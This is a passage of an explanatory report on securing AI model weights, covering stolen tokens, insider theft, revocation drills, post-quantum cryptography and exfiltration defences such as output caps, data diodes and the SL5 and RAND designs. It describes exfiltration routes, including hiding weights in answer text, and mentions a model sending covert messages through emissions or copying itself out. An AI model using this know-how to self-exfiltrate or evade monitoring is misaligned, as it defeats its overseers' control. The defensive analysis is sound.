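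Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works, but the HSM can unwrap a data key in well under a second, so a prepared thief can use a five-minute token before it expires. An attacker may also be able to repeat the theft. *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (SiliconANGLE, March 2026) described a flaw that could have exposed the short-lived tokens that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, uses for the code-hosting service GitHub. An attacker who could trigger such a flaw at will could get a new token whenever the old one expired.

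Many systems also issue a refresh token, which lasts much longer than an access token and lets a program request new access tokens without another login. In May 2026 Hackread reported that a software package with 27,000 weekly downloads was stealing OpenAI refresh tokens. Setting access tokens to expire after five minutes gives little protection if a thief has a refresh token that lasts for months. For accounts that can unwrap keys, the owner should turn off refresh tokens and require a new hardware login each time.

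### Requiring two people

Suppose 12 people can each change the broker's policy alone, and a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing any one person's credential. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. Requiring any two of the 12 to approve a change cuts the risk to about 2.3 percent. Requiring one person from each of two separate groups of three cuts it to (1 − 0.98³)², or about 0.35 percent, because only six people can approve changes and a thief has to steal a credential from each group.

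These figures are too optimistic if one theft can produce both approvals. A thief with a token-signing key like the one Storm-0558 had could log in as both approvers, and so could a help desk worker who can reset both accounts. Each approver should therefore sign the exact policy with a private key on their own hardware device, and the broker should check both signatures itself, without relying on the login service. The device should show a summary of the change, because malware on the approver's computer could otherwise display one policy and submit another.

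Separate teams should control the policy and the images, so that the release team can't approve a malicious image it builds and the policy team can't sign an image of its own. This separation fails if one cloud administrator manages both teams' accounts, because that administrator could act as either team.

The build machine also needs protection, because its output may differ from the reviewed source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call it "an extremely fruitful target". They cite a 2016 demonstration in which software for building SGX enclaves downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced those tools.

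A public log of signed images, like Apple's, reveals a malicious image but does not block it. The owner can use the log to stop malicious images by making the broker wait, for example, 24 hours after an image is logged before accepting it. Somebody has to check new entries during that time for this to work. The wait also delays urgent fixes, so the owner could let a third approver shorten it in an emergency.

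Replacing an image-signing key is slow when other people run the software. Hackread reported in 2026 that OpenAI had replaced the certificates for its Mac applications after downloading a compromised version of Axios, a programming library. Users had to update them before the old certificates stopped working in May. A model owner who runs all the machines can replace a signing key much faster than one whose customers run the model on their own premises.

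### The first secret

A machine that has just started needs a credential to request other credentials, but it doesn't have one yet. If a password is stored on its disk, anyone who copies the disk gets the password. Encrypting the password only creates another key to store. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also rule out hiding a secret in the image, because the image isn't encrypted and an attacker could find the secret by examining it.

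A machine with a TEE can authenticate to the broker by attestation, using a secret built into the chip at manufacture, so it doesn't need a stored password. The image needs only public information, such as the broker's public key, which lets the machine recognise the right broker. The image's measurement should cover this key so that the host can't replace it unnoticed.

The broker has the same problem when it starts, because it needs permission to use the HSM. If another broker is already running, it can check the new broker's attestation and vouch for it. If none is running, as may happen after a power failure, two HSM administrators have to check the attestation and authorize the new broker's public key, using their hardware devices. Staff should rehearse this, because under the pressure of an outage they may paste a permanent password into a settings file instead.

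A service without a TEE, such as a server that collects logs, can register its public key using a one-time code that an administrator creates and that expires after ten minutes. If a thief uses the code first, the real service's attempt fails, which should trigger an alarm. The thief has a valid identity until somebody responds, so a new service should have no permission over keys until an administrator has confirmed its registration.

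### Insiders

An insider has valid credentials, so hardware login and bound tokens do little to stop them. Two-person approval and giving fewer people access help more. For example, a programmer working on the inference software can use dummy weights, so they don't need permission to unwrap the real data key.

Insider theft can continue for a long time. Prosecutors accused the Google engineer Linwei Ding of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year. They also claimed that he copied material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. A jury convicted him in January 2026, Reuters reports. ABC does not mention keys or model weights among the files, but a 32-byte key would have been far easier to take than hundreds of documents.

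Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge three times to make it look as if he was in the building. A badge record shows only where the badge was, so if the owner requires two people to be present to use an HSM, each should also enter a PIN or use a fingerprint.

In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that they charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. According to the complaint, the recorder was behind a television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, according to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device,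 DOJ says*.

The charge is an allegation and does not concern key theft. For a model's owner, it mainly matters for secrets spoken aloud, such as a recovery code read over the phone. Key custodians should enter codes directly into the HSM and never speak them. They should do this in a room the owner has searched for recording devices, because a hidden camera could record a PIN.

### A revocation drill

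An owner may not be able to remove a suspect's access all at once. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access in stages before suspending it, and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. When access has to be removed in stages, the owner should start with any control over keys. The owner can run a drill to check that this removal takes effect.

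The team creates a test administrator with permission to unwrap a dummy data key. The administrator logs in, obtains every kind of token that real staff use, opens a connection to the HSM and signs an approval for a dummy policy. The team then revokes the administrator's access and notes the time. Every ten seconds, a program tries to unwrap the dummy key by each route and records the last success. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

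| Route | Last success after revocation | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| New login | None | The login service checks the account |
| Existing access token | 58 minutes | The HSM accepts it until it expires |
| Refresh token | Still working after 24 hours | Disabling the account did not cancel it |
| Open HSM connection | 6 hours | The HSM checks permission only at the start |
| Signed policy approval | Still valid after 24 hours | The broker does not check whether the signer still has authority |

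A thief needs only one successful request, so the team should fix every route, starting with those that never closed. After Storm-0558, Microsoft similarly had to revoke the stolen key and also clear related data that other systems had cached. The Board recommends linking all the tokens that come from one login, so an owner could find and cancel them together.

The team should next compare its own record of the test with the logs. Each success and refusal should appear in the logs with the account, machine, key and time. The team should also use the test administrator's account to try to delete a log entry, and confirm that the attempt fails.

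The Storm-0558 intrusion shows why this comparison matters. The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it had bought a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and had written its own alert for unusual entries. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so it couldn't examine its past activity. Microsoft first told the department that the group's access to its data was on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June.

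The Board recommends keeping the logs for a signing key while the key is active and for at least two years afterwards. For keys that protect weights, the owner should keep the logs for as long as the model would be worth stealing. If investigators later establish when a credential was stolen, the owner can then search the logs for every unwrapping between that date and the credential's last successful use, and treat each data key involved as stolen.

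## Whether the encryption algorithms will hold

Hardware modules, TEEs and strict logins keep keys away from thieves, but they don't stop a thief who can decrypt a file without its key or calculate a private key from the matching public key. Nobody has published a practical attack of either kind on the algorithms recommended for model weights, but announcements by AI companies and US agencies in late 2026 raised doubts about some of those algorithms.

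### What a thief gains if an algorithm fails

| Job | Usual algorithms | What a thief gains if they fail | Value of old recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting weights in storage, in memory and on links | AES | The weights, from any copy of the ciphertext | High |
| Delivering the data key and setting up encrypted connections | RSA, elliptic curves | The data key, from a record of its delivery | High |
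| Signing attestations, firmware, policies and logins | RSA, elliptic curves | The power to forge any of these | None once verifiers reject the old algorithm |

AES is the most likely to hold. Grover's algorithm, the best quantum method known for finding a key, would cut the work for a 256-bit key from 2^256 guesses to about 2^128 steps, which is still too many to carry out. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found an attack on a reduced version of AES, mostly without human help, but the attack does not break the full cipher.

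RSA and elliptic curves are more vulnerable. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer calculate a private key from the matching public key. No existing quantum computer is large enough, but researchers keep reducing the size required. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper dated 23 November 2026 in which researchers used AI to make the theoretical attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient.

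An attacker with such a computer could forge signatures as if they had stolen a chipmaker's root key. A list of approved machines wouldn't help, because the attacker could put any chip identifier in a forged certificate.

### Recording a key delivery and opening it later

An attacker can start on the data key before a large quantum computer exists. In the key-release exchange, the host carries every message between the machine and the broker, so a dishonest cloud administrator could do the following:

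1. Copy the terabyte of ciphertext from storage.
2. Save the machine's public key and the encrypted data key when the broker delivers it.
3. Years later, use a quantum computer to calculate the private key from the public key.
4. Decrypt the data key, then the weights.

The TEE deletes its private key after use, but neither that nor changing the data key stops an attacker who can recalculate the private key. The attacker needs to record only one delivery, and gets another chance each time a machine restarts.

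The host could also record the weights as they pass through the staging buffers to the GPUs. If the driver and the GPU agreed on their session keys using elliptic curves, an attacker who had also recorded that agreement could later decrypt the weights without the data key. The wrapped data key stored beside the weights is safe from this attack if the HSM wrapped it with AES. An owner who imports a wrapping key into a cloud HSM should check how the key is protected during the import, since an attacker who recorded the import could eventually decrypt every model that key protects.

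The danger depends on how long the weights stay valuable. Let M be the number of years until the owner replaces the vulnerable key exchange, L the number of years a model stays worth stealing, and Q the number of years until an attacker has a large enough quantum computer. Some recordings will still be worth opening if

M + L > Q

Suppose L is five years and Q is eight. If the replacement takes two years, every recorded model will have lost its value by year seven. If it takes four, recordings from the final year will still be useful when the computer arrives. A commercial model may lose most of its value within a few years as better ones replace it, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may stay dangerous for longer. Nobody knows Q, so the owner's best option is to reduce M.

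The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA did not mention model weights.

### The post-quantum standards

NIST, the US standards agency, has standardised algorithms that it expects to withstand attacks by quantum computers. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a shared key, and another, ML-DSA, creates and checks digital signatures.

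In ML-KEM, the recipient chooses a secret list of small numbers, s, and a list of small random errors, e. The public key consists of a table of numbers, A, and the result of

b = As + e

with all arithmetic modulo 3,329. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving ordinary simultaneous equations. With them, finding s is like finding the closest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

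The public key would be large if every number in the table A were independent, so ML-KEM builds A from blocks of 256 by 256 numbers in which one column determines all the others. The smallest version has two blocks along each side and the largest has four. Cryptographers call a lattice with such a pattern a "structured lattice". The pattern saves space but also gives attackers something to exploit.

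### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), the company had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. One of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

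The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, examined the result. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the width of a block, k is the number of blocks along a side, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the cost grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. To see the difference, take n^(log₂ n), ignoring k and all constants. It rises from 2^64 at n = 256 to 2^100 at n = 1,024, while an exponential cost such as 2^(n/2) rises from 2^128 to 2^512.

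The actual attack needs far more computation than this simplified formula suggests. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation and are already impractical. CIRG made this estimate with help from AI models, but the margin is so wide that even a large error would not make the current attack practical.

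Both standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the attack's cost grows exponentially with a polynomial in k. He thinks the effect on real encryption could depend strongly on whether researchers can improve this scaling. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the cost of breaking the standards. It advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support, which means a larger k.

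Anthropic still rates ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but says the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). CIRG agrees that the three papers are meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices.

Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. However, CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that do run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. CIRG describes their running time as slightly below exponential but doesn't say how much computation they would need for real key sizes. Progress on these attacks would matter sooner than progress on attacks that need a quantum computer.

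### What the US agencies disclosed

On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate release that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat".

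These descriptions are compatible. A discovery could be significant because it will become practical in a few years, or because it already affects a small number of systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not identify the affected cryptography in their joint statement, so outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

The NSA also published guidance for national security systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and sign software, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. It continued to recommend the lattice standards and, for systems that can't move to them yet, suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

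Hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's advice. They urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026).

### What remains speculation

Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers, and they note that the NSA mentioned several companies. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing on something "a big deal", and that researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public. Since Anthropic's papers were already public, he probably meant something else.

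A security executive suggested that a rumour that AI had cracked 2,048-bit RSA had prompted the NSA's advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. But *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

The NSA would be unlikely to suggest 3,072-bit RSA, even as a stopgap, if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every size. Eight companies, some of which had made the discoveries or received briefings, would also be unlikely to recommend ML-KEM if they knew how to break it. This advice is indirect evidence, and it doesn't rule out an unpublished attack on smaller RSA keys or on elliptic curves.

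### Combining old and new algorithms

An owner can protect the delivery of the data key without buying new processors. Software in the TEE generates the key pair, and the processor signs only a hash that covers the public key, so the software can switch to ML-KEM. CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics. A hybrid version of the exchange could work like this:

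1. The TEE generates an ML-KEM key pair and an elliptic-curve key pair, and includes both public keys in the hash that the processor signs.
2. The broker checks the attestation and uses the two public keys to establish two shared secrets, s₁ and s₂.
3. Both sides compute K = Hash(s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ m), where m is a record of the messages exchanged.
4. The broker encrypts the data key with AES, using K as the key.

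An attacker has to recover both secrets to compute K. The elliptic curve still protects the data key if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, and ML-KEM still protects it if someone builds a quantum computer large enough to break the elliptic curve. The broker and the approved software should both refuse to use the elliptic curve alone, because an attacker might otherwise trick them into dropping ML-KEM by pretending that the other side doesn't support it.

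This hybrid fails if a quantum computer arrives and somebody also makes an attack like Anthropic's practical. To guard against that, the owner could add a third algorithm, such as HQC, which NIST chose as a backup because it uses different mathematics. Another option is an algorithm based on unstructured lattices. Its public keys are roughly 10 to 20 kilobytes, which can burden a busy website but not a machine that requests one key before loading a terabyte of weights. The owner needs well-tested software for any algorithm they add, because a programming mistake could leak the secret.

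The links between the driver and the GPUs are harder to change because the GPU's firmware has to support the new key exchange too. An owner should ask NVIDIA about this separately, since a post-quantum connection to the broker doesn't protect recorded GPU transfers.

### Attestation keys and boot code fixed in silicon

Replacing the signature algorithms is less urgent than replacing those used for key delivery, because a forged attestation won't work on a broker that has already stopped accepting the old algorithm. But the signature algorithms take longer to replace because they are built into the hardware.

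When a processor starts, it first runs code from read-only memory on the chip. This code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, using a public key or hash fixed during production. If the code supports only RSA or elliptic curves, no update can add support for ML-DSA. An attacker who could forge the signature could load malicious firmware and give it the newest version number. On SEV-SNP, which ties the attestation key to that number, the chip would give the malicious firmware a valid key.

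Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 launched with elliptic-curve attestation signatures. A firmware update could in principle derive a new ML-DSA key from a chip's fused secret, but the manufacturer would have to certify the new key, and every broker would need updated software. The report format may also have to change. AMD's original SEV-SNP report reserves 512 bytes for the signature, but the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes. The new key would also be only as trustworthy as the boot code that checks the firmware.

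The NSA warns that hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which a machine's other security checks depend, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and it tells operators to plan to replace them where necessary (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*).

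These rules don't bind a private AI developer, but they are a useful guide for buying hardware. A server bought in 2027 and used for six years would still be running in 2033. The buyer should first ask NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD which algorithm checks the firmware, which signs the attestations, and whether an update can change either. Both algorithms matter, because a chip that checks its boot code with a post-quantum algorithm but signs attestations with an elliptic-curve key would still be open to forged reports.

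For machines that can't be upgraded, the NSA recommends isolation and monitoring. A broker could accept requests from them only over a private network and only with a separate post-quantum signature from the datacenter. A forged attestation alone would then not be enough to get the data key, although an insider at the datacenter might still be able to supply the required signature.

### Are keys still weaker than ciphers?

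In the known cases, the weak point has still been keys and credentials. The LastPass thief and the researchers who entered OpenAI's repository did not break any cipher, and Microsoft's leading explanation for the Storm-0558 key theft was a staff mistake. A specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine in November said that attackers "very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even bad cryptography", and go after its implementation instead.

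None of the results published in late 2026 changes this for AES-256, which protects the weights themselves. The claim is less certain for public-key algorithms, because breaking one gives an attacker private keys without getting into the devices that hold them. An owner can revoke a single stolen key, but a broken algorithm exposes every key that uses it, including keys in well-guarded HSMs, and lets attackers decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. A break is much less likely than a stolen password in any given year, but the owner can't undo the damage. Hybrid key delivery is therefore worth adding now, although weak logins and excessive permissions are the more immediate danger.

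## Theft that needs no key, and the defences it calls for

Even if every key in the example is safe and the ciphers hold, the eight-GPU machine still contains a terabyte of decrypted weights, and it must send answers to the outside. A thief might smuggle the weights out with those answers, infer them from side effects of the computation, or copy what the model does without accessing the weights.

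### Approved software that leaks

As the Contrast flaws showed, an attacker can take over approved software while its attestation stays valid. If that software is the inference program, which has to read every weight, the attacker gets the weights. The TEE's isolation then also hides the attacker's activity from security tools on the host.

Weights can also leak by accident. An engineer debugging a numerical error may log part of a layer. A crash may save the program's memory to a file, and Microsoft once thought it had lost its token-signing key this way. The owner should switch off crash dumps on machines that hold real weights, and restrict logs to numbers and fixed codes. Engineers who need more detail can reproduce the fault with dummy weights.

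Some leaks come from combining operations that are harmless on their own. A GPU runs a model as a sequence of small programs called kernels. One approved kernel might copy data within protected memory, and another might send the contents of an output buffer to the user. A hostile host that controls their order could use the first to copy weights into the buffer and the second to send them out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls this a composition attack and notes that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

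The draft standard suggests two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could check that kernels run only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small kernels into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. The second remedy doesn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it may complicate the developer's engineering. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether either remedy is feasible for training, inference and research on a model's internal workings.

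Reducing the amount of code inside the TEE helps against all these faults. The owner can remove remote login, command shells and any library that the model doesn't use, which leaves auditors less to read. For the most critical parts, the owner can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification ninth in importance among the field's needs, as a way to rule out specific actions such as unauthorised copying. A proof is realistic for a small program that checks outgoing messages, but much harder for an operating system with GPU drivers.

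### Side channels

The repeated ciphertexts described earlier reveal little about the weights, which don't change after loading. But the intermediate results computed from the weights change constantly, and a program may write these results to the same addresses repeatedly.

HyperTheft, an attack published in 2024, uses ciphertext patterns to steal a neural network running in a processor TEE. The attacker trains a second network that takes the recorded patterns as input and produces weights for a copy of the stolen network. These weights don't have to match the originals, as long as the copy behaves like the original.

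The attack threatens owners who run small models on processors. It is much less of a threat to the example machine, where the GPUs do most of the arithmetic and most intermediate results stay in GPU memory, which the host can't read. Data that cross to the processor go through the encrypted channel described earlier, which hides repeats. The attacker's network would also have to produce a trillion numbers, far more than the networks in the HyperTheft experiments contained. On the processor, the features that hide ciphertexts from host software also block the attack, unless the attacker has an interposer.

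Timing attacks reveal less about a model. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that send traffic over a shared PCIe connection and measure how much the victim's traffic delays it, which reveals only coarse properties such as the model's size or architecture. Other researchers have used power consumption or the way a GPU switches between programs, but Jain and colleagues say these methods typically leak indirect information and need strong assumptions about what the attacker can observe. Knowing the architecture would help a thief who has the weights, but it doesn't replace them.

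The SL5 draft still plans for a state that can record electromagnetic emissions from outside the building. It requires shielded racks that cut the power of signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model could vary a machine's emissions to send covert messages. They count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, though this version of the draft has no measures specifically for it.

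### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly use it with their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities from a model whose weights it can't get.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government likely knew. The companies allegedly hid their location by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

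A TEE does not prevent this kind of theft. It stops the host from reading the weights, but it has to deliver answers to any customer the service accepts. The customer doesn't need the data key, and an attestation would only confirm that the answers came from the real model.

Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so ten billion tokens come to about 40 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the size of the example model. The recommended defences therefore focus on monitoring accounts and restricting answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as continuous use without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit, and groups of accounts that act together. Providers can verify customers' identities, limit how much reasoning an answer contains,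 or quietly switch a suspect to a weaker model. The agencies warn that the companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A provider that degrades answers also risks harming customers it has wrongly suspected.

A model copied by distillation has its own weights and may not match the original on every task. An owner worried about a competitor should treat distillation as seriously as theft of the weights. For an owner worried about a dangerous ability, the first step is to find out whether the public service's answers ever show that ability.

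### Capping outgoing data

Traffic limits like Anthropic's also slow a thief who has reached the decrypted weights. A separate hardware device on the only outgoing connection should enforce these limits, because the thief may control the software on the inference machine.

For the 1-terabyte example, suppose the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, or about 0.93 megabits per second. That is enough for about 2.5 billion tokens of text. A thief who could use the whole allowance would need 100 days for a full copy. But answers to users normally take up part of it. If they use 8 gigabytes a day, a thief who doesn't want to disrupt the service has only 2 gigabytes a day left.

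| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Time at 2 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 100 days | 500 days |
| A version with 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 50 days | 250 days |
| Half the layers, at 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 25 days | 125 days |
| The data key | 32 bytes | Less than a millisecond | Less than 2 milliseconds |

A thief who controls the software could compress the weights before sending them, so the owner should base the cap on outgoing data on the size of the smallest useful copy, which may be much smaller than the original file.

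A thief who steals half of a model's layers doesn't have a working model, because each layer depends on the output of the one before it, but could try to train replacements for the missing layers or come back for the rest. A thief who already has an earlier version needs only the differences between the two, which may compress to a small fraction of the full size if the models differ only slightly. The same is true of a fine-tuned version of a published model, because the thief can download the original.

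The cap has to apply to the whole site. If each of the owner's 40 machines had its own cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled all of them could copy a different fortieth of the model from each and finish in two and a half days.

A cap only delays the theft, so the owner also has to look for it. One check is to compare the outgoing data with the answers that customers received. If the billing records show 2 billion tokens in a day, about 8 gigabytes should have left. If the device counted 10, the extra 2 gigabytes need an explanation. The records should come from outside the inference machine, since a thief inside it could invent answers to account for the extra data.

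### One narrow exit and one-way links

The owner can also restrict what kind of data leaves. A small program at the exit might accept only text answers up to a fixed length. The thief would then have to hide the weights in plausible text, a technique called steganography. If each token hid one bit, 2.5 billion tokens a day would carry about 310 megabytes, and the thief would need almost nine years to take the full terabyte. Meaningless text could carry far more, but it is easier to spot. This defence is weaker for a model that produces images or audio, because those larger files can hide more data.

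A restricted exit only works if there is no other way out. Requests, software updates and new settings all have to get in, and an ordinary network connection carries data in both directions. A data diode solves this with a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who takes over the receiving machine can't use the link to send weights back.

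Diodes complicate ordinary networking because the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or request a missing piece. The sender has to repeat messages or add error-correcting data instead. A diode that carries logs out of the site stops anyone from sending commands in through it, but it could still carry weights out, so that link should count towards the cap.

### The SL5 standard

Version 0.1 of Thiergart and colleagues' standard, dated March 2026, combines a cap with an isolated network. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from AI companies. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1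 billion.

The company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Only machines in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated group within that network unrelated to Intel's SGX enclaves, can access the weights directly. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits the rate at which data can leave it. The draft gives no figure for this limit, but says it should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker, and that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs. To stay under the limit, a company could remove the model's reasoning from its answers or summarise results before sending them out.

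The draft calls for the accelerator to protect itself without relying on the processor. The accelerator decrypts incoming data in memory that the host can't reach, and encrypts them again before they leave. A dedicated component in the accelerator stores the keys. Accelerators must also be able to attest their state, authenticate one another and encrypt the links between them. All the code they run, including individual kernels, must be signed.

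Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products fall short, because NVIDIA's Blackwell still relies on a processor TEE and vendors exclude physical attacks. Their draft therefore calls for tamper protection wherever data are in plaintext, which might include erasing the data when the chip detects an attack. It tells buyers to raise these requirements with chip makers while a chip is being designed, because nobody can add the protections afterwards.

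Operations on weights or their keys need approval from two people. For weights, at least one approver must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it.

**Trust in the chip maker.** The company still has to trust the manufacturer, which installs each accelerator's identity key and signs its firmware. Under the draft, the company tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. It also inspects critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. These checks could catch a missing feature or a crude modification, but a well-hidden backdoor might pass them.

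The cap and the building protect the weights without relying on the chip. If an attestation key leaks, the thief still has to get the weights past the cap or carry them out of the building. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and wireless devices are banned. These measures protect against physical attacks better than having the broker check a machine's location, but they rely on the company's vetting. The draft expresses doubt that private vetting is good enough against a capable state and suggests government help may be necessary.

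Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because all code there has to be tested and signed first. Experiments that AI models design and run take place on the wider isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Quick experiments are therefore still possible, but work on the model's internals has to go through the slower process of testing and signing.

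Training across several sites is a larger problem, because Weight Enclaves in different facilities can't connect directly over a network, and transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these restrictions may make distributed training infeasible. They speculate that couriers could carry training updates between sites once a day.

The isolated network also has no publicly accessible systems, so a company couldn't use it to serve ordinary customers. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose model may be most valuable for internal work. Keeping the model internal would also deny outsiders the answers they need for distillation. A company that earns most of its revenue from the same model would have to give up that revenue or keep a copy under weaker protection.

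### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses the narrower task of protecting trained models at SL5 in facilities that only run them. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes and formally verified protocols. Because these facilities don't train models, they don't need the large data exchanges between sites that cause problems for the SL5 standard.

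The published strategy emphasises separation. A diode controls which way data move between two parts of the site, but it doesn't control who can read the memory inside either part or unwrap the data key, so an owner would still need the TEE and key measures that RAND's 2024 study recommends at SL5.

**Trust in the chip maker.** RAND proposes designing the system from the overall concept down to the circuits, including only the features it needs and using formal methods for the components that require high assurance. This makes the owner less dependent on complicated commercial products at the boundaries. An engineer can check that a diode has no return path much more easily than that a GPU has no backdoor. A formal proof covers the design, so the owner still has to check that the factory built it as specified. Proving the protocols between the parts also does not verify the accelerators inside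 them.

**Connectivity and ease of change.** The facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software makes attestation simpler because the list of approved measurements rarely changes, but the owner can't easily replace an outdated model or quickly fix a flaw. RAND accepts that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

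| | Thiergart and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running trained models |
| Main barrier to copying weights out | A hardware cap on outgoing data | Separated parts, one-way links and verified protocols |
| Outside connections | None | Limited |
| Software changes | Allowed after testing and signing | Software is fixed |
| Readiness | Depends partly on future accelerators | Possible with proven technology, according to RAND |

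The two documents disagree about how soon SL5 is possible. RAND says that the facilities it describes can be built today, while Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Much of the disagreement probably comes from their different purposes, since a site that only runs a fixed model can give up flexibility that a research company needs. But RAND still recommends detailed engineering and prototypes for its design, so its claim is a judgement about feasibility and isn't based on a working installation.

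A developer could use both approaches by training a model on an isolated network and then delivering the encrypted weights to an inference site on physical media. For a commercial service that must serve millions of customers and update its software every week, the cap and the restricted exit are easier to adopt than either complete design.

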